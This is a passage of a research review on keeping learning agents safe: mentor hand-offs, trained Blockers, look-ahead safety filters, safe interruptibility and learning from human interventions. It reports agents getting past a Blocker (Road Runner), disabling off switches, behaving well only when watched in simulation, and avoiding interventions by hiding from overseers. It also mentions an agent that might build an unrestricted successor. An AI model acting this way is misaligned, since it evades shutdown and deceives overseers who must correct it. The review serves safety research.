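In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar effect from an ordinary Bayesian agent by changing the rewards it believes possible. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for worlds where it receives a large negative reward, −L. Once the agent has learned to expect rewards near 1, it believes that trying something new could lose it much more than it could gain.

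Suppose L is 100 and the robot believes that a fall would bring −100 at every step. Crossing the rug then has an expected value of 0.96 × 0.9 − 0.04 × 100, or about −3.1, so the robot cleans the near room. It would do the same for any L above about 9.

The agent hands control to a mentor in two cases. It does so for one step whenever the best value it can expect is −1 or less. At random times, it lets a mentor act for a longer stretch to learn what the mentor knows. In front of the rug, only the second case applies, because the near room has a value of 0.5. If the owner then crosses safely, the robot learns that the floor is solid and can cross by itself afterward.

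An agent can have several mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen prove a regret of order T^(2/3+ε) against the best of them for any ε above zero, which means that the agent falls noticeably short of that mentor on a shrinking share of steps. Again, the comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so protection from traps has to come from a separate safety theorem. By that theorem, the agent never triggers an event E before a mentor has done so, provided that

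L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C).

K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event E, and C is a fixed constant. The shorter this program, the more weight the agent's prior gives to worlds that behave normally until E happens and then give −L forever. If L is large enough, even a small probability of such a world lowers the expected value after E to −1 or below, so the agent avoids E or lets a mentor act. Unlike the bound for the 2020 agent, this condition does not depend on how much probability the agent gives to the true world.

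The protection requires a large L for events that take more than a few bits to describe, because each extra bit doubles the required L. The proven limit on how often the agent hands over control because of low expected value grows in proportion to L. For a 20-bit event, L must be about a million even if C is zero. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a true world that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is then about 7 billion steps. The actual number may be much lower, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

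The random handovers add to this. In the schedule that Ebtekar and Cohen analyse, the agent starts one at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and it lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a mentor is in control about 70% of the time around step one million and 26% around step one billion. The share tends to zero, but the mentor would still be in control much of the time for most of any realistic run.

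The agent also treats all novelty alike, so it may refuse a harmless or useful step that no mentor has taken. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent will not achieve outcomes that require abilities beyond those of the mentors. They add that the agent might build a successor without its restrictions, and a mentor who later took control might be unable to stop that successor.

### The two doors again

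In the Heaven or Hell problem, both doors look the same and waiting in the hallway earns nothing. We assume the robot thinks each door is equally likely to lead to the cellar, and we keep the same settings as before.

Kosoy's robot asks immediately, because each door is one that the owner would never open in one of the two possible houses. The pessimistic robot also asks immediately, because everything it could do has a worst-case value of 0. Mentee expects to gain 2 bits from watching the owner, so it asks with a probability of about 11% on its first step. Otherwise it guesses, which gives it a 44% chance of ending up in the cellar. The robot in Golden Handcuffs gives either door an expected value of about −50 and the hallway a value of 0, so it waits in the hallway without asking until a random handover begins. Early in a run, that takes only a step or two.

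### If the true world is missing

All four guarantees require that the true world be among those the agent considers. If every house on the robot's list has solid floor under the rug, the houses do not differ there, so none of the rules gives the robot a reason to ask about stairs. Kosoy's finite list is easy to compute with but is likely to leave out the real house. The other three designs can include every computable world, which makes the assumption much weaker but makes exact calculation infeasible.

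In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that no list of possible worlds short enough to compute with can contain the real one, because the real world includes the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. They tested agents on a choice between two slot machines that paid out with probabilities of 30% and 70%. In risky worlds, the better machine occasionally made the player lose 1,000 points. An ordinary Bayesian agent that thought risky worlds had a probability of 1%, when the true figure was 99%, suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs. A cautious agent, which assumed the worse of the two kinds of world, did so in only 4%, as did a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. When almost all worlds were safe, the cautious agent's median loss was 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for the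 Bayesian agent.

None of these agents could ask a mentor, and all of them assigned some probability to risky worlds. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the probabilities are wrong, which is a milder problem than when a world is missing from the agent's prior. Cohen and Hutter's form of pessimism might not have helped, because with the same 1% prior, an agent with a β of 95% would have ignored the risky worlds at first.

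### Computation and the mentor

Of the four designs here, only Mentee has a published test against traps, and that test used a rough approximation of the full agent in a grid world. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only for very simple sets of worlds. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is not computable. They hope neural networks can approximate it, since recent work suggests that these networks already favour simple explanations in a similar way. But they say experiments will have to show whether it can be both safe and useful on real tasks. An approximation might also drop the improbable worlds on which the safety proofs depend.

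Kosoy's mentor must also avoid every trap, which requires them to know the true world in some sense. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy regards this requirement as unrealistic but necessary to guarantee near-optimal reward, for the same reason that an agent without help fails in the two-door example. If the mentor has only well-calibrated beliefs about the world, the agent can still learn to do about as well as anyone could with those beliefs.

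The safety theorems for the two pessimistic designs hold if the mentor never causes the catastrophe, even if the mentor cannot recognise it in advance. Cohen and Hutter consider this an advantage over relying on a person to intervene, because people may never cause a complicated disaster themselves yet fail to notice when a machine is heading for one. But a mentor who takes over partway through has to continue from the agent's current situation. An owner who would never have driven a robot onto the rug may not know how to get it off when its front wheels are already over the stairs.

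## Can a person who watches every step prevent every catastrophe?

An overseer who checks each action before the robot carries it out can stop mistakes that the robot would never ask about. To prevent every catastrophe, the overseer has to recognise each dangerous action in time and have a safe one to replace it. The overseer also has to keep watching for as long as the robot learns, which can take millions of steps, so researchers have tried to train a program to take over.

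### A gate between the agent and the world

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) places a program between the agent and its environment. Through it, a person can change the agent's actions before they reach the environment, and states and rewards before they reach the agent. The program works with any learning algorithm.

Its main use for safety is action pruning, which means removing dangerous actions from the agent's options. In one example, an agent moves around a grid where the goal gives a reward of 1 and lava gives −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the person blocks the move. The program then sends the agent its unchanged position and a reward of −200 or less, with no sign that a person stepped in. The program stores the blocked move and blocks it automatically from then on, so on a small grid the person can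 leave after the agent has tried every catastrophic move once.

The person can decide which actions to block using approximate estimates of how good each one is. Suppose the owner's estimates of the long-run value of each action are never off by more than β. If the program blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate, it never blocks the best action, and every action it allows is at most 4β worse than the best. With β = 5 and estimates of 60 for turning back, 52 for cleaning along the edge and 20 for crossing the rug, the program blocks only the crossing. The 4β limit, here 20 points, applies to each action separately, so repeated mistakes can still add up.

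Abel and colleagues tested pruning in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, and counted it as a catastrophe when the paddle exceeded a speed limit. A program, rather than a person, blocked actions. After 400,000 actions, an unprotected agent had learned to avoid high speeds and played almost as well as the protected one, but its total reward over the whole run was about five times worse.

A robot with a camera never sees exactly the same image twice, so a stored list of blocked moves is of little use to it. Abel and colleagues therefore suggested training a classifier on the person's decisions, so that it could also classify moves in new situations.

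### Training a Blocker

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, carried out this plan with real overseers. They count as catastrophic any action that the overseer finds unacceptable under all circumstances, even at the very start of training. This covers more than the loss of long-run reward. An owner can stop the robot from smashing the heirloom vase even if the reward counts only clean floor. The method has three stages:

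1. A person watches a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person sends a safe one to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward.
2. The researchers pause the game and train the Blocker, a neural network that learns from the recorded images, actions and decisions which actions the person would block.
3. The game resumes at full speed for 12 to 24 hours with the Blocker in the person's place. The Blocker stays on for good.

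The Blocker scores each action and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless action, so Saunders and colleagues chose a low threshold and accepted some needless blocks.

They tested the method on three Atari games. Nothing in these games does real harm, so they declared certain outcomes catastrophic:

| Game | Catastrophe | Replacement action | Result with oversight |
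|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | Move up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | The same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | The agent chooses again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, the Blocker cut deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, so the agent still died about 100 times per million frames. The blocks and penalties change what an agent learns, but Saunders and colleagues did not find that this hurt its performance.

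The Pong Blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained on. One of them had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker still stopped it every time. But the catastrophe in Pong depends only on the position and movement of one paddle. In Road Runner there are many ways to die, and the agent had a reason to look for them.

### How an agent got past its Blocker

Dying at the right moment in Road Runner sends the player back to repeat part of the first level. For an agent that has not mastered the second level, this earns more points than continuing. An early Blocker prevented the agent from doing this in the usual way, and deaths stayed rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way: it ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently failed to recognise the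 danger in this unusual position, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight.

Saunders and colleagues went back to the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. After retraining, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The repair was easy, but they could make it only because the deaths had exposed the problem, and those deaths did no harm because they happened in a game.

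The failure also shows why a good score on held-out examples is weak evidence that a Blocker is safe. Those examples come from while the person was watching, and the agent later reaches new situations. If getting past the Blocker earns the agent more reward, ordinary trial and error also becomes a search for the Blocker's errors. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back from time to time to label new situations.

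### Why a penalty is not enough

Saunders and colleagues compared the Blocker with a simpler method, which lets the agent cause a catastrophe and then punishes it severely. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty higher than anything the agent could win in a game, so causing a catastrophe was never worth it. The punished agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to fall to zero in any of the three games.

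Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had already explained how this can happen. A neural network keeps changing as it learns. Once an agent avoids catastrophes, they make up a shrinking share of its training data, until almost no examples remain to keep the network's rating of them low. The policy can then drift back to the old mistake, and the agent has to be penalized again to relearn to avoid it. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

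Saunders and colleagues looked for it in an agent that had mastered Pong under the Blocker. They counted how often the agent tried to enter the forbidden zone, with its learning switched on or off. They also varied whether the agent chose at random according to its policy's probabilities or always took the most probable action. These are the attempts per 1,000 games:

| Choice of action | Learning on | Learning off |
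|---|---|---|
| Random, by the policy's probabilities | 12 | 3 |
| Always the most probable action | 79 | 0 |

When the agent always took its most probable action but kept learning, it attempted catastrophic actions more often, so random choices alone did not cause the attempts. They stopped completely only when the agent neither learned nor chose at random. This does not prove that forgetting was the cause, because switching off learning prevents every kind of drift. But after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still swung between one in a billion and 30%, which is what forgetting would produce.

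Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe is near. Half of its training examples come from a permanent store of dangerous situations, however rare such situations become. The agent loses reward in proportion to the predicted danger. This can stop the agent from repeating a mistake indefinitely, but the second network learns from catastrophes that have already happened. A Blocker can prevent the first catastrophe because a person has labelled the attempt before it succeeded.

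### How long someone has to watch

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time, C, as

C = t × ρ × N.

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic attempts the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to watch for each such attempt. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives

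0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds,

or about 4.4 hours.

The ratio ρ was low because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. The more careful an agent is, the longer its overseer has to wait for examples of what to block, so collecting the same 120 examples with an agent that careful from the start would have taken 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days of watching around the clock, or 333 eight-hour working days, to teach the Blocker one very simple rule.

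One way to save time is to make the agent attempt more dangerous actions while someone is there to stop them. In Space Invaders, the agent began at the left of the screen, and after a few penalties it stayed there, away from the other barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that labelling would have taken 70 hours this way, so they started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) sometimes started their simulated robots next to an obstacle and hid the penalty for hitting it, so the robots would not learn to stay away too soon. Each label took about 0.1 seconds, and the labelling phase lasted three to five hours.

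Another way is to collect more varied examples. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues trained one Blocker on data from an agent that learned a model of its environment, and another on data from an agent without such a model. In a simple navigation task with 500 to 2,000 labelled steps, the first Blocker predicted the person's interventions 20% more accurately on average. They think this was because its data covered a better range of situations.

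Neither approach helps much if the agent takes a long time to reach the danger. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can die by walking off ledges in many rooms. Saunders and colleagues estimated that an agent of that time might need 100 million frames to find all these rooms, and that a person would have to watch for at least a year. At 0.8 seconds per frame, watching would take two and a half years.

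### When the last moment is too late

All the catastrophes in the three games were "locally avoidable", meaning the agent could still prevent them just before they happened. For example, a paddle one step from the forbidden zone can move up. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. By the time the ball is about to pass the paddle, no action can save the point. In an example from Abel and colleagues, a driver at walking pace can brake just before an obstacle, but at high speed someone has to notice the danger much sooner. An overseer doesn't need to be good at the task to block locally avoidable catastrophes, but to prevent other catastrophes, the overseer has to see where the agent's present course will lead.

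Xu and colleagues tested the difference with a simulated puck that had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In one version the puck could stop at once, and in the other it needed about 13 steps to brake from full speed. The method of Saunders and colleagues, adapted to this task, worked in the first version but failed in the second. Xu and colleagues then added a learned model of how the puck moves. Before each action, their program simulates several steps ahead and has the Blocker check every simulated state. If the check finds a catastrophe, the program searches for a safer action while there is still time to brake. This brought catastrophes almost to zero in both versions. But the program has to simulate enough steps, and the designer must know the task well enough to choose that number.

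The same problem arises for software. *StepSafe* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that use software tools. During training, the monitor reviews recordings of agents at work and earns credit for prevention only if it intervenes before the harm occurs.

The overseer also has to keep up with the agent. Saunders and colleagues assume that nobody can judge an observation in less than about 0.1 seconds, and in Pong their overseer needed 0.8. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would have to run at an eighth of its normal speed to give the overseer that long for each one. It is easy to slow down a game, but not a falling glass or a car on a motorway. Even where slowing down is possible, it may make learning take too long.

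### Dangers that the overseer does not recognise

Suppose a cleaning robot clears some floor by pushing a box of old newspapers against an electric heater that a timer turns on at night. The owner would probably never put the box there, but may see nothing wrong while watching the robot do it.

Cohen and colleagues accept that if people can recognise risky actions as they arise, blocking those actions is a better solution than their own agent, Mentee, because it interferes least with an agent that otherwise works well. But they believe that in complex environments, people may be unable to recognise some very dangerous sequences of actions, and may avoid them only because they are complicated and unfamiliar. The fact that an overseer has never caused a fire is therefore poor evidence that the overseer would stop a robot from causing one.

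The proposed solution is to leave exploration to the mentor, who only has to act as usual and does not have to spot dangers. But when Mentee acts for itself, it may still put the box next to the heater because it expects a reward for the clean floor.

Saunders and colleagues also mention blocking any action that seems to lead to an unfamiliar state and sending it to a person to judge later. This gives the person time to think about the heater, but it works only if the program detects every dangerous new state and the person judges each one correctly. A box and a heater are familiar objects, so the program might not detect anything new in the scene.

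A third approach starts from the damage. Almost anyone can recognise a fire or a spill after it has happened, and a program may be able to work backwards to find when it became unavoidable.

### Safety filters that look ahead

Since 2025, several groups have built learned safety filters that do this. A filter checks each action a robot proposes and replaces it if it looks dangerous, much as a Blocker does. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. People label only the images in which something has visibly gone wrong. The filter then computes a safety value for each state s:

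V(s) = min{ℓ(s), the highest V that any action can lead to next}.

The margin ℓ(s) is negative if the failure has already happened, while V(s) is negative as soon as the robot can no longer avoid it. Suppose ℓ is the robot's distance from the edge of the stairs, and the robot needs 15 cm to stop at its current speed. At 20 cm from the edge, it can stop with 5 cm to spare, so V is 5. At 10 cm, it will go 5 cm past the edge even if it brakes fully, so V is −5 although nothing has gone wrong yet. The filter takes over before V reaches zero.

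Nakamura and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one recorded failure, the filter identified the fall as unavoidable at step 14, although the blocks didn't lie flat until step 28. In 50 attempts, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20%. On a real arm, such a filter also kept a human operator from spilling sweets out of an open bag. The overseers no longer had to judge what would lead to a spill, but the world model had to learn it from examples, including real spills in 150 of the 1,300 training recordings.

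A world model can also be wrong about situations missing from its data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulation in which a car drove into a danger zone that the model had never seen, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The researchers therefore trained several prediction networks and had the filter treat strong disagreement between them as a failure. On a simulated task of pulling a block out of a stack, the robot failed in 41% of attempts without a filter, 30% with the older kind and 20% with the new one. The new filter overrode the robot at about 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the older kind. Seo and colleagues do not claim that it guarantees zero failures.

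This partly answers the recognition objection, since nobody has to know why an unfamiliar situation is dangerous. But a network can also be wrong about scenes that resemble its training data, and then its copies may all agree on the wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) makes the filter more cautious when the model's recent predictions were wrong. The 2017 Blocker was also limited because it learned one fixed set of catastrophes. With *AnySafe* (2025), a user can change what the filter must prevent by giving it an image of the unwanted outcome while the robot is running.

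### The price of missing very little

A filter that blocked everything would never miss a catastrophe, so a filter's miss rate means little unless we also know how many safe actions it blocks. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measured both for a ball rolling through a simulated maze with a randomly placed block. The researchers scored 598 known hazards with the filter and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score, which gives a new hazard of the same kind at most a 2% chance of getting through. At this setting, three types of filter blocked between 16% and 32% of safe actions. When the permitted miss rate was reduced to 0.2%, the best filter blocked 28% of safe actions, up from 16%.

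The 2% limit is also an average over all hazards, so a filter can meet it and still miss many hazards of one kind. One filter relied on a world model that had discarded the block's position, although the block was visible in the camera images. The filter stayed within the overall limit because it caught most collisions with walls, but it let through 15% of the hazards that the block caused. A filter with its own image network, trained only on safety labels, let through 3% of them. It also cut the share of runs that ended in a collision from 48% to 7%, and the ball reached its goal as often as without a filter.

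Mootz and colleagues calibrated the threshold on random actions, and their proof does not yet cover actions that a planner chooses. The Road Runner agent got past its Blocker for a similar reason. Its later behaviour differed from the behaviour the Blocker had been trained on.

Other recent systems automate interventions that have little to do with danger. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to detect when a real robot arm has stopped making progress and steer it back to a more promising position. Across five tasks, people had to control the arm for 14.6% of its training steps instead of 34.3%, and its average success rate rose from 81% to 88%. Because the program reacts to stalled progress, it may miss an arm that is moving steadily towards an accident. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), learns alongside the robot and decides when to step in and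 when to hand back control, but a person still stands by to take over if the robot becomes unsafe.

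## What does an agent learn from being interrupted?

When an overseer blocks an agent's action or takes the controls, the intervention changes the agent's experience and may change what it learns. The agent may learn to avoid the overseer instead of the danger, or to rely on being rescued. Roboticists also use interventions deliberately to teach robots, and the results depend on which part of the intervention the robot learns from.

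### The robot that stayed inside

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes inside and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore yields only about 0.5 points on average. The robot learns to stay inside because the shutdowns changed the task, even though the designers chose the right reward.

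Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually acts as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before. In their model, an interruption temporarily forces the agent to follow a different policy. The learning algorithm receives the same data as if the agent had chosen those actions. Whether this distorts learning depends on how the algorithm updates its estimates.

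Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate the long-run value Q of each action in each state. Suppose an action earns a reward r and leads to a state s′. Both algorithms then move their estimate for that action towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q of any action in s′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · (the Q of the action that the agent actually takes in s′)

Here γ is the discount factor. In a smaller example from the same paper, γ is 0.5. In warehouse terms, the robot earns 0.9 for a step inside and 1 for a step of outdoor work, but an interruption outdoors forces it to take an action that earns 0. Suppose the robot starts with the correct values for a world without interruptions. Continuing to work outdoors is then worth 2, and stopping is worth 1. When the robot goes out, its targets are:

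| Algorithm | No interruption on the next step | Interruption on the next step | Average if half of the trips are interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Sarsa | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1.75 |

Staying inside forever is worth 1.8. Sarsa's estimate for going out drops to 1.75 and then keeps falling as the reduced values feed into one another, so the robot stays inside. Q-learning always uses the best action available in the next state, even if the overseer prevented it, so the robot keeps going out. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change, called Safe-Sarsa, which computes the target from an action that the agent's own policy would have chosen instead of the one the overseer imposed.

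The proofs for these algorithms assume that the agent can get from every state to every other, which rules out traps. They also require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. An overseer who always stopped the robot at the top stair would prevent this, so the theorem requires interruptions to fail occasionally. In one of the paper's schedules, with its constant set to 1, the stop button fails once in 100 presses after 10,000 visits to the same state. Such a failure is harmless when the robot is in the rain, but at the top of the stairs it could let the robot fall.

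A safely interruptible robot also learns nothing from the interruption itself. The warehouse robot will keep going out in the rain, and someone will have to fetch it each time. A designer wants this if the reason for the interruption has nothing to do with the task, but if the overseer stepped in because the action was bad, the agent has missed a chance to learn that.

### Agents that work around the overseer

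*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to overseers who can change an action in any way, even after inspecting the agent's whole policy. In one test, an agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the option it did not choose. Doing the task honestly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in either place. If the agent enters the real task, the overseer first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the overseer aborts the real task and the agent gets −3 points.

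Langlois and Everitt trained four kinds of agent 100 times each, and each kind learned the same behaviour every time. Their modified Sarsa makes the same change as Safe-Sarsa. Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward, without estimating the value of single actions. The last column shows what the agents learned in a separate test, where an overseer could stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch.

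| Learning method | Preferred task | Exploits the flaw in simulation | Exploits the flaw in reality | Disables its off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Yes | Tries to | No |
| Modified Sarsa | Real | Yes | Tries to | No |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulated | Yes | Tries to | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Real | No | Yes | Yes |

Q-learning and modified Sarsa behave as if nobody would change their actions. The overseer stops them in the real task every time, so they average −2.6 points per episode. Ordinary Sarsa allows for oversight in later steps but not in the current one, so it avoids the real task and averages 0.6. Evolution strategies find a policy that behaves well in the simulation but exploits the reward's flaw in the real task. It averages 2.7 points, while an honest agent would average 1.8. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning agent is preferable despite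 its low score, because its failures reveal the flaw to the overseer.

An agent that ignores changes to its actions also ignores damage to itself. In a third test, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but doing so made many of its later actions random. The agents that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and those that disabled the switch avoided it.

A designer can decide whether Q-learning accounts for an overseer's intervention by choosing which action the algorithm records. Q-learning ignores the overseer if the algorithm records the action that was carried out, but treats the intervention as part of the environment if it records the action the agent proposed. Abel and colleagues' program records the proposed action when it blocks a step into lava and reports an unchanged position and a penalty. This teaches the agent to avoid the lava, but also gives it a reason to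 find any way it can to avoid being blocked.

The proofs cover agents that store a separate value for every action in every state. Even in small grids, Langlois and Everitt found that individual runs of modified Sarsa sometimes switched between leaving the off switch alone and disabling it. Robots that learn from camera images rely on neural networks, so these results suggest how they might respond to interruption but don't guarantee it.

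### Copying the correction

The simplest way to learn from an intervention is to copy what the person did. A robot that only imitates recorded demonstrations makes small errors that lead it into situations the demonstrations did not cover, where it makes larger errors. As Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) explain in *RLIF*, the robot's total loss can therefore grow with the square of the task's length. In HG-DAgger (Kelly and colleagues, 2019), a person watches the robot and takes over when it does badly. The robot then adds the person's actions to its examples and retrains. These examples come from situations that the robot's own errors lead to, so the loss grows only in proportion to the task's length.

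Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, similarly combined demonstrations and interventions for a simulated drone. The combination needed less time and data than standard supervised learning.

But a robot that copies corrections can't become much better than the person who gives them. Luo, Dong and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, but it should learn to avoid that situation.

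### Learning from the moment of intervention

People often notice a mistake more easily than they can correct it. RLIF, the method of Luo, Dong and colleagues, therefore learns from when a person intervenes. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. Reinforcement learning spreads the penalty back to earlier steps, so a self-driving car, for example, learns to slow down before the driver has to brake. The method needs no other reward, and the person's corrections do not have to be good.

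In simulations, RLIF learned from experts who acted badly but usually knew when the robot was doing worse than they would. On a two-legged walking task, where 100 is the score of a very good policy, RLIF reached 103 with help from an expert who scored about 20, while HG-DAgger reached 12 with the same expert. When that expert intervened at random moments, RLIF reached only 19. On a real robot arm with a human operator, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole with a 100% success rate. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate.

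RLIF is designed to teach the robot to avoid interventions, which is what Orseau and Armstrong wanted to prevent. This does little harm if the only way to avoid an intervention is to do the task well, as with an arm fixed to a bench. A cleaning robot trained this way could also avoid interventions by working where its owner cannot see it.

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses both the correction and its timing. Whenever a person takes over, the algorithm moves the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the action the agent wanted to take towards −1. It then spreads these values to other steps using the Q-learning update rule, with no reward from the task.

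Peng and colleagues had considered giving a reward of +1 for every step under human control. In a preliminary experiment, an agent trained this way learned nothing useful, however much help it got. They explain that it could collect the most reward by always misbehaving, so that the person would stay in control. Their final method removes this incentive by giving a low value to the action that made the person take over.

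### Combining corrections with rewards

A robot can also learn from both a person's corrections and its own successes. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025) describes a system called HIL-SERL that does this. An operator first records 20 to 30 demonstrations and trains a program to recognise from camera images whether the task is complete. The robot then practises, receiving a reward only for success, while the operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when needed. Half of the data for each update comes from stored demonstrations and corrections, so their share does not shrink as the robot makes more attempts of its own.

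The tasks included inserting a memory card into a computer, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt with two arms. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6. The finished policies succeeded in every test, usually 100 per task, without human help. Policies trained by imitation, mostly with HG-DAgger and a similar amount of human help, succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and were slower. A hundred successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

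To see how much the corrections contributed, Luo, Xu and colleagues removed them and provided 200 demonstrations instead. Success fell from 100% to 48% on the memory card task and to 0% on fitting a car dashboard. The robot still learned to flip an object in a pan with 100% success. This movement is too fast for useful corrections, so the full system had not relied on them for that task either.

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, applies a similar idea to a much larger model. It starts with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. A second network estimates how long the robot still needs to finish the task. The system labels an action as good if it improves this estimate enough, and labels every human correction as good regardless of the estimate. The model trains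 on both good and bad actions with their labels, and is then prompted to produce good ones.

Amin and colleagues trained a robot in two rounds to assemble cardboard boxes, with 600 trials without corrections and 360 with them in each round. If the corrected trials had the same ten-minute limit as the tests, they would take up to 60 hours of an operator's time per round. After the second round, the robot completed twice as many boxes per hour and folded and labelled about 90% of boxes within the time limit.

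The robot did not always need corrections. Two rounds of 300 trials without corrections raised its success rate at folding T-shirts and shorts above 90% and the number of items it folded per hour by 50%. In a stricter test, it learned to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 trials, also without corrections. Amin and colleagues conclude that corrections help with large mistakes and with finding new solutions, but not with subtler qualities such as speed. People still had to reset the scene and judge whether each attempt had succeeded.

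### Newer systems and disputed comparisons

Several groups have since tried to get more out of each correction. In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the successful human examples to learn a separate estimate of how valuable each situation is, which then guides the robot's own estimates. The robot may depart from the person's actions without penalty as long as it stays close to what people have done. On five tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap and routing cables, their robot reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of training and finished at 91.7% to 100%.

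They also tested HIL-SERL on the same robot with the same demonstrations, and it succeeded in only 0% to 16.7% of attempts, compared with 5% to 86.7% for HG-DAgger. These results are hard to reconcile with the perfect scores of Luo, Xu and colleagues. The tasks and robots were different, most of the training runs were shorter, and each group was testing its own method against a rival. Such a system's success rate in one laboratory is therefore a poor guide to its success rate in another.

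Other work addresses the uneven quality of human corrections. *BEE* (2026) describes a system that learns which directions of movement people correct consistently. The robot follows the corrections closely in those directions and has more freedom in others. The system succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average across three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two earlier methods. It also needed the fewest interventions on the real tasks. *ROVE* (2026) deals with humanoid robots, which are so hard to control remotely that a robot copying its operator may learn hesitant or even wrong movements. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) mentions two other approaches. RaC learns from human corrections how to recover from errors in long tasks, and HAPO uses interventions to steer vision-language-action models away from unsatisfactory motions.

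### Stepping in late or too often

Rescuing an agent late can make its mistake look like a good move. Suppose the cleaning robot gets stuck on the rug over the top stair, and its owner takes over and steers it to the rooms beyond, where it earns a reward of 1 after 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, driving onto the rug then appears to be worth 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, even if the robot could never have got off the rug by itself. Luo, Wang and colleagues point out this problem in a method that learns from recorded outcomes.

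HIL-SERL should be less vulnerable because its target, like Safe-Sarsa's, values the next situation by what the robot's own policy would do there. But this works only if the robot accurately estimates the value of its own actions, which it does not do early in training. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn operators not to keep giving long interventions that end in success, because these lead the robot to overestimate how well it will do. They found that robots improved faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let the robots explore.

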